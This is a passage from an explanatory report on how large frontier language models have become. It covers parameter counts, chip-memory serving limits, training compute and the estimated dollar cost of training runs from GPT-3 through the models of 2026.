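| 1,000 trillion | 82 | 43 | 34 |

The 200-billion-parameter model costs 35 percent more to train, but the savings from running it cover the difference once users have received 17 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million users who each get 1,000 tokens a day would reach that in less than six months. Beyond about 120 trillion tokens, the smallest of the three models becomes the cheapest overall.

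The saving has a limit because the data requirement rises steeply as the model shrinks. By the same formula, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 200 trillion training tokens, and below roughly 64 billion parameters no amount of data would be enough. These figures are extrapolated from small training runs, so the exact thresholds are unreliable. The real break-even point probably comes sooner than the table shows, since chips usually have lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

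Meta's Llama models show the effect. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both include a 70-billion-parameter model, but Meta increased its training data from 2 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, or more than 200 per parameter.

A second way to get more out of a small model is distillation, in which a developer trains it to match a larger one. In the simplest version, the large model generates the training text. In others, the small model learns from the large model's internal results, such as the probabilities it gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that followed. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, the largest models in use shrank more than the largest models in existence did. Meta later said that it had trained Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, partly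 on the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, which has nearly 2 trillion. It released Maverick in April 2025 without releasing Behemoth.

Erdil's next cause, the switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, is a good explanation of why GPT-4 was not far larger but a poor one of why its successors were smaller, because OpenAI had probably already switched when it trained GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the leaked figure of 280 billion active parameters, that implies about 12 trillion training tokens, or 43 per active parameter, more than twice the 20 that Chinchilla's law recommends.

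Long reasoning made speed more valuable. A model that answers immediately only has to generate text as fast as the user reads. If it first writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token the user sees, it has to produce eleven times as much text, and the user waits for all of it. With that much reasoning, the service with 100 million users in the example above would reach the break-even point in about two weeks. Erdil expected this to push OpenAI in particular towards smaller models.

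The last cause is synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model. It lets a developer spend more compute on training without enlarging the model or using more tokens. Training on a token from the web takes six operations per active parameter. If a model ten times as large generates the token first, that adds 20 operations per active parameter of the model being trained, for a total of 26. Developers also discard much of the text they generate, which further raises the total for each token they train on.

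Erdil did not try to measure how much each cause contributed. Demand and overtraining are the best supported, because their effect is directly visible in Llama's published figures and the calculations hold under a wide range of assumptions. His case for distillation, reasoning and synthetic data in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an informed guess, because the companies behind those models disclose very little.

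He did not expect models to keep shrinking. The change of scaling law could happen only once, and demand was unlikely to jump again as it had in 2023. Better chips would also favour larger models. With the same small inference budget, a small model that can reason at length may beat a large one, but as the budget grows, the small model starts failing to follow long texts and missing patterns that the larger model would detect.

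### How large a model can chips serve?

Chips also limited model size, and that limit changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. A rough estimate of it requires only the amount of fast memory on the chips, how fast they can read it, and the speed users expect from the model.

A server's fast memory has to hold both the model's weights and the KV cache, the attention results stored for every conversation in progress. A server with eight H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. Developers can store weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, so if the weights take half the memory, the server can hold 640 billion parameters.

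Reading the weights also takes time. A server handles many users' requests at once, and together these use nearly all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so the chips read all the weights for each new token. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, and about 12 to read the half that holds the weights.

If the model does not fit on one server, the developer can put the first layers on one server and the later layers on the next, and each token passes through them in turn. Each server adds 12 milliseconds to read its weights. Reading the KV cache adds about 12 milliseconds in total, however many servers there are, because each server reads only the caches of the requests it is working on at that moment. A pass through the model therefore takes about 36 milliseconds with two servers and 48 with three.

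Suppose users expect up to 80 tokens a second. In speculative decoding, a small network drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, it must finish within 37.5 milliseconds. A model split across two servers can meet that limit, but one split across three cannot, so the largest model that H100s can serve at this speed has about 1.3 trillion parameters.

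Nvidia's GB200 system raised the limit about twentyfold. It links 72 chip packages in one rack, nine times as many as the H100 server, and each package has 2.4 times the memory of an H100. Reading all of that memory takes about 24 milliseconds, as on the H100, so two racks are fast enough, and together they can hold over 27 trillion parameters. The later GB300 has more memory per package but reads it no faster, so two racks would miss the speed target. Using one rack limits the model to about 20 trillion parameters.

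Whether a developer wants a model that large depends on its training compute. When Meta planned Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, its experiments favoured about 40 training tokens per parameter. In a mixture of experts with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, the best ratio is about three times higher, or 120 tokens per active parameter. Compute is then 6 × N × 120N = 720N², where N is the number of active parameters. The table assumes training runs of three months at 40 percent utilisation, on clusters of roughly the size that the largest developers had:

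| Year of release | Training chips | Compute (FLOP) | Best active count | Best total count | Largest total that chips could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000 to 25,000 A100s | 2 × 10²⁵ | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 2 × 10²⁶ | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 6 × 10²⁶ | 900 billion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion (new racks) |
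| 2026 | 200,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |

In 2024 developers could train a model more than three times as large as they could serve at a good speed. The serving limit, about a trillion parameters, gave them a reason to shrink their models, which Erdil did not include in his list of reasons. It cannot be the whole explanation, because his estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are well below that limit. By 2026 the new racks had removed the limit, and training compute again determined the best size, around 10 trillion parameters.

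A developer could exceed these limits by accepting slower and more expensive output. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before it had many of the new racks, and charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Erdil estimated that even 2024 chips could serve a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for about $3,000 per million tokens. He doubted that many customers would pay that, because the model would cost almost as much as hiring a person.

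The figure of 10 trillion assumes that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays at 120 as compute grows. The ratio may instead rise, as one newer scaling law predicts, and doubling it would cut the optimal number of active parameters by about 30 percent. Both predictions were fitted to training runs hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the largest ones of 2026, so the constant ratio is largely a convenient assumption.

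The share of active parameters is just as uncertain. Recent Chinese models have 20 to 30 times as many total parameters as active ones. If American developers did the same with the compute in the table, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters would be about 240, and the best model would have 950 billion active parameters and 28 trillion in total, slightly more than two GB200 racks could serve. But Chinese developers have less training compute, and adding inactive parameters improves a model with little extra compute when more active ones would take too much. For a fixed total, a model with more active parameters performs better, so a developer with plenty of compute has less reason to leave so many inactive.

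The memory limit is also less firm than it looks from the calculation. DeepSeek spread the experts of DeepSeek-V3 over many servers connected by an ordinary network, which is slower than the links inside a rack but lets a model be larger than one rack can hold. The slower network adds a delay in every layer, so the total delay for each token grows with the number of layers.

A 10-trillion-parameter model would also need about 160 trillion training tokens, ten times what Meta used for Llama 3. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much usable data they have. If they run short, they can repeat data or put the compute into more parameters, and both make models larger than the calculation suggests. For 2028, the same method yields about 240 trillion parameters, 24 times as many as for 2026, from a training run only 15 times as large. Estimates that far ahead are little more than illustrations,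 and much of this increase comes from assuming that models will by then have 30 times as many total parameters as active ones and that developers will run out of new data.

### The published sizes of 2025 and 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the largest of the models with a published size and downloadable weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The table lists the largest multimodal models of the two years. Figures for the Kimi models come from Moonshot and from NVIDIA's (2026) documentation for Kimi K2.5, and those for Behemoth and ERNIE 5.0 come from announcements by Meta and Baidu. The rest come from *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

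| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, announced only) | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 14% | Text, images |
| November 2025 | ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | 2.4 trillion | under 72 billion | under 3% | Text, images, audio, video |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | Text, images, video |
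| July 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab's model | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% | Text and other data |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Text, images, video |
| September 2026 | MiMo (Xiaomi) | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 4.1% | Text, images, audio, video |
| October 2026 | Meta's open model | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | Text and other data |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% | Text, images |
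| November 2026 | Meituan's model | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 3% | Text and other data |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Text, images |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training after the main run, so it doesn't raise the size record. Alibaba announced Qwen3-Max in September 2025 with more than a trillion parameters, but the model handles only text.

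Vision accounts for hardly any of these totals. Raschka usually describes only the part of a model that processes text, but this leaves out little. The vision encoder of Kimi K2.5, for example, has 400 million parameters, 0.04 percent of the model. Moonshot started from a finished text model, Kimi K2, and continued its training on text and images together. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) contrasts this with the conventional approach, in which developers add images late in training and then make them half or more of the data. The models in the table are large because language models have become large, and developers now routinely add vision to most of them.

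The largest published models had not grown again by late 2026 when measured by active parameters, the number used on each token. Kimi K3 has about one and a half times GPT-4's leaked total parameter count, but little more than a third of its active parameters. It also has fewer active parameters than GPT-3 had in 2020. Behemoth is the only model in the table with as many active parameters as GPT-4, and it has about half as many as PaLM-E.

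Reports of record-size models also need checking against earlier Chinese models. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reported that, before Kimi K3, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro led the Chinese industry with 1.6 trillion parameters each. That can be true only of open models, because Baidu had announced ERNIE 5.0, with 2.4 trillion parameters, eight months before. Alibaba's M6-10T, from 2021, remains larger than any of them, although its training run was tiny. The same article reported that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was preparing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters.

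Kimi K3's design fits the memory explanation well. Moonshot AI trained it to work with 4-bit weights, so its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is more than twice the memory of an eight-chip H100 server but a tenth of a GB200 rack's. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips because inference is more efficient when more chips share fast connections.

Moonshot also saved memory in Kimi K3's attention layers, most of which keep a fixed-size summary of the conversation instead of a growing record. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the text network in Kimi K2.5, but by Raschka's figures it stores 27 kibibytes for each token of a conversation, compared with 68.6 for the older network. A conversation of a million tokens therefore takes up about 29 gigabytes instead of 74, which leaves the server room for more users or a larger model.

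Each layer of Kimi K3 has 896 experts, of which each token uses 16. Each layer of Kimi K2.5 has 384, of which each token uses eight, plus one more that every token uses. Moonshot says the new design and better training methods together make Kimi K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. It has not said how much of this comes from the larger number of experts.

### Claims about undisclosed models

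The table omits the strongest models of late 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4) because their developers don't publish model sizes. The figures circulating for Claude's size come mostly from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic.

*Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (alby13, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Musk said Grok 4.20, the model then behind xAI's chatbot, had half a trillion parameters and was half the size of Claude Sonnet and a tenth the size of Claude Opus. This would give Sonnet about 1 trillion parameters and Opus about 5 trillion. The source is a blog post written with the help of AI, and it does not link the remark to any evidence about Claude.

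Musk may have heard these figures from engineers who had worked at Anthropic, or he may have estimated them from speed and price, as anyone could. He also had an incentive to give large figures for Claude, since he was presenting Grok as very strong for its size. The claim is physically plausible, because a 5-trillion-parameter model fits easily in one GB200 rack, but so do models of many other sizes.

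Musk's statements about his own models are better evidence, but they are hard to reconcile. He had told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for Grok 4, six times as many as the later Grok 4.20. xAI may have replaced a large model with a much smaller one, as Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024. Or the two figures may count different things.

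On 8 April 2026 Musk announced that xAI was training seven models, the largest of which had 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. BASENOR's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), a post on a shop's blog, quotes his comment that there was "Some catching up to do", which suggests that he believed competitors already had models of this size. The largest model matches the 10 trillion parameters that the calculation from chips and training compute gives for 2026. This match supports the calculation less than it seems to, because anyone choosing the assumptions would have known the numbers in circulation. Also, a model that has only started training is still far from being offered to customers.

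### Has growth stopped since 2021?

In May 2026 the market research firm Omdia published a figure that seems to contradict much of this. According to its *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. The announcement does not name the models or specify the kind of parameter count.

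Growth of 5 percent a year for five years adds up to 28 percent. Several pairs of models can serve as the start and the end of the period, and they give very different rates:

| First model | Last model | Count | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0 (June 2021) | Llama 4 Behemoth (April 2025) | Total | 3% |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (June 2021) | ERNIE 5.0 (November 2025) | Total | 7% |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (June 2021) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Total | 10% |
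| M6-10T (October 2021) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Total | −24% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (October 2021) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Active | −29% |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Total | 57% |

Omdia most likely calculated its number from total parameters, starting with a Chinese or Google mixture-of-experts model of 1.6 to 1.75 trillion parameters and ending with one of about 2 trillion. This compares a model that hardly anyone used, and that took less compute to train than GPT-3, with commercial products. It also requires leaving out M6-10T. Starting instead from GPT-3, one of the largest models that customers could use in 2021, gives growth of more than 50 percent a year.

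The finding is therefore correct for the record holders but misleading about the models in use, and it predates Kimi K3 by two months. If Musk's figure for Claude Opus is right, total parameters had already grown by more than 20 percent a year since Wu Dao 2.0.

Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell attributes much of the slowdown to agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent can look up a fact or run a calculation on an ordinary processor, which costs less than storing the knowledge in parameters on an AI chip. Agents are a reasonable addition to Erdil's causes for recent years, but they cannot explain why growth stopped in 2021 or why models shrank in 2023 and 2024, because few people used them then.

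## How much compute and money did the largest models take to train?

Active parameter counts hardly grew after 2023, but developers used more and more compute for training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Costs rose more slowly, because a dollar bought more compute each year, but by 2025 the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

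### The compute record

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the latest from mid-2025. The table shows some of the largest, with GPT-3 for comparison. The figure for Grok 4 comes from a separate estimate.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Confidence | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text only) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | OpenAI's own figure | published | 175 billion |
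| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and training time | low precision | 280 billion (leaked) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores and hardware details | low precision | undisclosed |
| Llama 3.1 405B (text only) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | high precision | 405 billion |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | low precision | undisclosed |
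| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, training time and xAI's statements | high precision | undisclosed |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (announced) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | high precision, preliminary | 288 billion |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | speculative | undisclosed |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 | no label | undisclosed |

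The figures for Meta's models are the most reliable because Meta published their parameter and token counts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

When a developer discloses neither the number of training tokens nor the hardware used, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models whose compute it knows, finds the compute that matches the new model's score, and takes the median over all the benchmarks. It tested the method by leaving out known models one at a time, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, where the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI gives no figures for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 because the method does not work for them, as their scores also rise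 when they compute for longer before answering.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so even the low end is almost twice the estimate based on benchmarks. The hardware estimate deserves more weight because it draws on satellite images of the data centre.

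The Grok figures depend on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours, xAI would have needed 57 percent utilisation in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the usual range. Either one of the two numbers is somewhat inaccurate, or xAI did part of the work in a faster 8-bit format.

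The only figures for 2026 are guesses. Some outsiders assume that the largest models of that spring took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, as much as 200,000 H100s can perform in three months. Anthropic and OpenAI have not confirmed this figure.

Record training compute rose about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year. That is at the lower end of Epoch AI's interval for annual growth, which covers the five largest models at any time, not just the record holder.

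Most of the growth in training compute came from using more data. Llama 3.1 405B has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Meta trained it on 52 times as many tokens, so it took 121 times the compute. Behemoth has almost the same number of active parameters as GPT-4, according to GPT-4's leaked count. It took two and a half times the compute because Meta trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 12 trillion for GPT-4.

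The best models often used less compute than the largest ones. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), noted that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found better returns in post-training, where a developer trains the model on tasks and extended reasoning after the main run.

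Until late 2024, post-training typically took about a hundredth as much compute as the main training run. Epoch AI roughly estimated that new reasoning techniques, applied in post-training, then let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the compute in the main run. In its example, a $20 million main run with $2 million of reasoning post-training would match a $200 million main run with $2 million of ordinary post-training. OpenAI could not simply apply the new techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size, because that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but has not disclosed their training compute.

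### What GPT-4's final run cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful cost estimates. It covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Its preferred method calculates the cost of a training run as the value the hardware loses during the run plus the cost of electricity.

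The calculation starts with the purchase price. An A100 chip sold for $15,000 in 2020. A complete server cost about 1.66 times as much as the eight chips in it, and the network connecting the servers added another 23 percent:

$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip

This comes to about $770 million for the roughly 25,000 A100s that outsiders usually think were used to train GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate the purchase cost at $800 million.

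OpenAI could keep using the hardware afterwards, so only part of that price belongs to GPT-4. Chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assumed a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72 percent of its price after one year. GPT-4's training began roughly 21 months after the first A100s reached customers, by which time each chip's share of the cluster was worth

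$30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) ≈ $17,400

Next comes the amount of use. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At a utilisation of one third, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 56 million chip-hours, or 6,400 chip-years. For a short run, Cottier and colleagues treat the loss of value as a straight line at the initial rate, 0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 32 percent a year:

$17,400 × 6,400 × 0.32 ≈ $36 million

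Electricity adds about $3 million, for 37 gigawatt-hours at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. This estimate assumes that each chip and its share of the server draw at most 0.8 kilowatts. It also follows Cottier and colleagues in assuming that GPU servers average 75 percent of their maximum power and that cooling and power distribution add 10 percent in the largest companies' data centres. The total is $39 million, close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

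Across all the models studied, chips account for 44 percent of this kind of cost, the rest of the server for 29 percent, networking for 17 percent and energy for 9 percent. The method leaves out the building, its staff and the training data.

The cost estimates are uncertain by a factor of three or four, mainly because outsiders rarely know how many chip-hours a training run used or what the developer paid for its chips. For GPT-4, the 90 percent interval runs from about $12 million to $160 million. The assumed depreciation rate matters less. More than doubling it, to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, raises the estimates by only 30 percent on average, because chips that lose value faster during the run are also worth less when it starts.

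### Renting the chips instead

Cottier and colleagues estimated cloud-rental costs by multiplying chip-hours by the hourly price for a three-year commitment. They used this price even for shorter runs because large customers negotiate discounts. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 published an early set of these estimates, including $78 million for GPT-4, or about $1.40 per chip-hour over 56 million chip-hours. At the $2.939 per chip-hour that Lohn and Musser quoted in 2022, the same usage would have cost $165 million.

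Rental estimates were about twice as high as the amortised ones on average, because a cloud company has to recover the cost of buildings, staff and idle chips, and make a profit. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised figure because most leading developers own their chips or have private agreements with those who do.

The choice of method matters most for Google, which designs its own chips, TPUs, and has never sold them. Cottier and colleagues therefore had to guess what a TPU costs Google. For the fourth version, their low estimate was the manufacturing cost, about $2,200, and their high estimate was the price of a GPU with similar performance, about $12,100. They used the geometric mean, $5,200. This gave a cost of $30 million for Gemini Ultra, less than for GPT-4, even though Gemini Ultra took more than twice the compute. The AI Index's rental estimate for Gemini Ultra was $191 million,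 more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. The two methods rank the models in opposite order, and so much depends on the price of a TPU that we can't tell which model cost more.

Cottier and colleagues checked their methods against two models whose costs and hardware use they knew independently. Meta trained OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3, for 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, a total of $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. BLOOM, an open model of similar size, probably cost about $1.2 million to train. The rental method gave $2 million and the amortised method $0.8 million. The amortised estimate was too low in both cases, though two small models are a weak test.

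### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments, failed attempts and the pay of researchers and engineers as well as the final training run.

The cost estimates assume that a project uses between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run, with a median of 2.2. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14 percent to the compute of the main model. Meta estimated that OPT-175B took roughly twice the compute of its final run in total, and BLOOM's developers used about 63 percent of their compute on smaller models. Including this additional compute raised the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4 from less than $40 million to $90 million.

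Staff costs are harder to estimate. OpenAI credited 284 people with work on GPT-4, but many contributed only briefly. Cottier and colleagues assumed a median of 20 percent of full-time work per person and $330,000 a year in pay, including company shares. Those medians correspond to about 57 full-time employees and $19 million a year.

Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the four projects' total cost, hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The hardware share includes server parts other than the AI chips (15 to 22 percent of the total cost) and networking (9 to 13 percent). If hardware's share of GPT-4's cost was in the same range, the whole project cost between $140 million and $190 million.

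The staff share depends heavily on how one values shares in a private company. Without them it falls to between 19 and 33 percent.

### Has the growth in cost held up?

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. An earlier summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), gave the same rate for 45 models. Costs estimated from rental prices grew 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate is more robust than any single cost estimate, because an error that makes every estimate too low by the same factor does not affect it. However, the rate rises to about 3-fold a year if models trained on Google's TPUs are excluded.

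"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" projected that the most expensive training run would pass $1 billion by the start of 2027. The projection assumes that costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a rate at which the 25-fold increase takes 3.7 years.

Grok 4 is the best test of the trend so far. Epoch AI estimated that it cost $490 million to train, whether calculated from rental prices of about $2 per H100-hour or from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. The cost rose twelvefold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 2.9-fold a year, which is at the top of the interval that Cottier and colleagues gave.

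Later evidence conflicts:

- A version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* from September 2025 still gave the growth rate as 2.4.
- In *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI now gives 3.5, without a method or an interval. This is about what one gets by dividing the fivefold growth in compute by the 1.49-fold annual gain in chip performance per dollar.
- Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charted the record in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and found it roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. Over the whole period since GPT-4, that is only twofold a year.

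Poleg's lower rate probably results from secrecy. A chart of the record stays flat when developers disclose too little for anyone to estimate the cost of newer models. Tenfold growth is also close to what Grok 4 had already reached in July 2025. The rate of 2.4 therefore looks slightly low for 2023 to 2025, and nobody can measure it properly for the year after that. Starting from GPT-4's cost, growth of 2.4-fold a year would bring the cost to about $1.1 billion by December 2026, and growth of 3.5-fold would bring it to more than $4 billion.

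A billion-dollar training run in 2026 is likely, though the evidence is indirect. Renting 200,000 H100s for three months at $2 an hour each costs almost $900 million, and the leading developers had clusters of about that size or larger. Their budgets would also allow it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half of that went to research and training, as in 2025, and final training runs took a tenth of that half, as in 2024, OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion on final runs that year.

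Some developers expected a billion-dollar training run much earlier. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that a single training run would cost close to a billion dollars that year. The largest run of 2024 whose cost outsiders can estimate was probably GPT-4.5's. Taking the geometric mean of each of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices gives a cost of about $390 million.

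Anthropic's models were far cheaper to train. Amodei later said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and comments from the company suggest a similar amount for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He also said Anthropic did not use a larger or more expensive model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicts Erdil's guess that the company had distilled it from one.

### Why published costs differ by a factor of ten or more

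For GPT-4 alone, figures in circulation span a factor of twenty:

| Costs included | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware's loss of value during the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Chip rental for the final run, long-term price | $78 million |
| Sam Altman's remark, contents unspecified | over $100 million |
| Whole project, with experiments and staff | $140–190 million |
| Chip rental for the final run, price quoted in 2022 | $165 million |
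| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and he said it had cost more. He may have been counting experiments and salaries, or OpenAI may have paid more for its chips than Cottier and colleagues assumed, so his answer does not show that their $40 million estimate is wrong.

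Unlike the other cost measures, the purchase price is the money a developer (or its cloud provider) must raise before training can start. It has grown 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the cost of training runs, and is ten to a hundred times as large. By 2026, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre required $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

DeepSeek-V3 became the best-known example of a low training cost. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training the model had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.576 million. Many commentators compared this with the $100 million or more for GPT-4 and concluded that DeepSeek had made AI about twenty times cheaper.

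The two figures cover different things, since DeepSeek stated that its own excluded earlier research and experiments. The fair comparison is with GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million, which is still 14 times as high. DeepSeek-V3 cost less because it used less compute and newer chips. It has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Each dollar of rent also bought about 2.2 times as many operations on the newer chips. DeepSeek's achievement was to train such a strong model with so little compute, as the price it paid for each operation was unremarkable. The model handles only text, so its cost is weak evidence of what multimodal models cost to train.

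The cost that experiments add to the final training runs varies by company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Reports based on investor documents put OpenAI's training compute at $3 billion and listed another $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a larger expense. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading this expense over two years, so it counted the full $2 billion. The final training runs of every model that OpenAI released over roughly the following year, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, cost about $500 million, or about a tenth of the $5 billion.

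Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public:

| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
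| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the leaders can learn from them which ideas work and so skip many experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not, and the error margins on all three are wide.

These shares are hard to reconcile with the assumption by Cottier and colleagues that a project takes about 2.2 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 was about ten times its spending on final runs. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's budget includes research for models that it may release years later or never. Experiments also use chips less fully than final runs do, so they account for a larger share of spending than of FLOP. Even so, 2.2 is probably too low for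 recent models. If DeepSeek divided its spending as any of the three companies did, the compute for DeepSeek-V3's research and training would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

Total spending has grown faster than most estimates of the cost of single runs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. These figures include the cost of serving users, so they don't show how much any one model cost to train.

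### The extra cost of images, audio and video

Adding vision to a finished language model usually accounts for a modest share of the total training compute and cost. The multimodal stage of Apertus 1.5 added about 13 percent to the compute of the text training. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 2 trillion further tokens after adding vision. That would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 16 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the model's total training compute, at an amortised cost of around $6 million.

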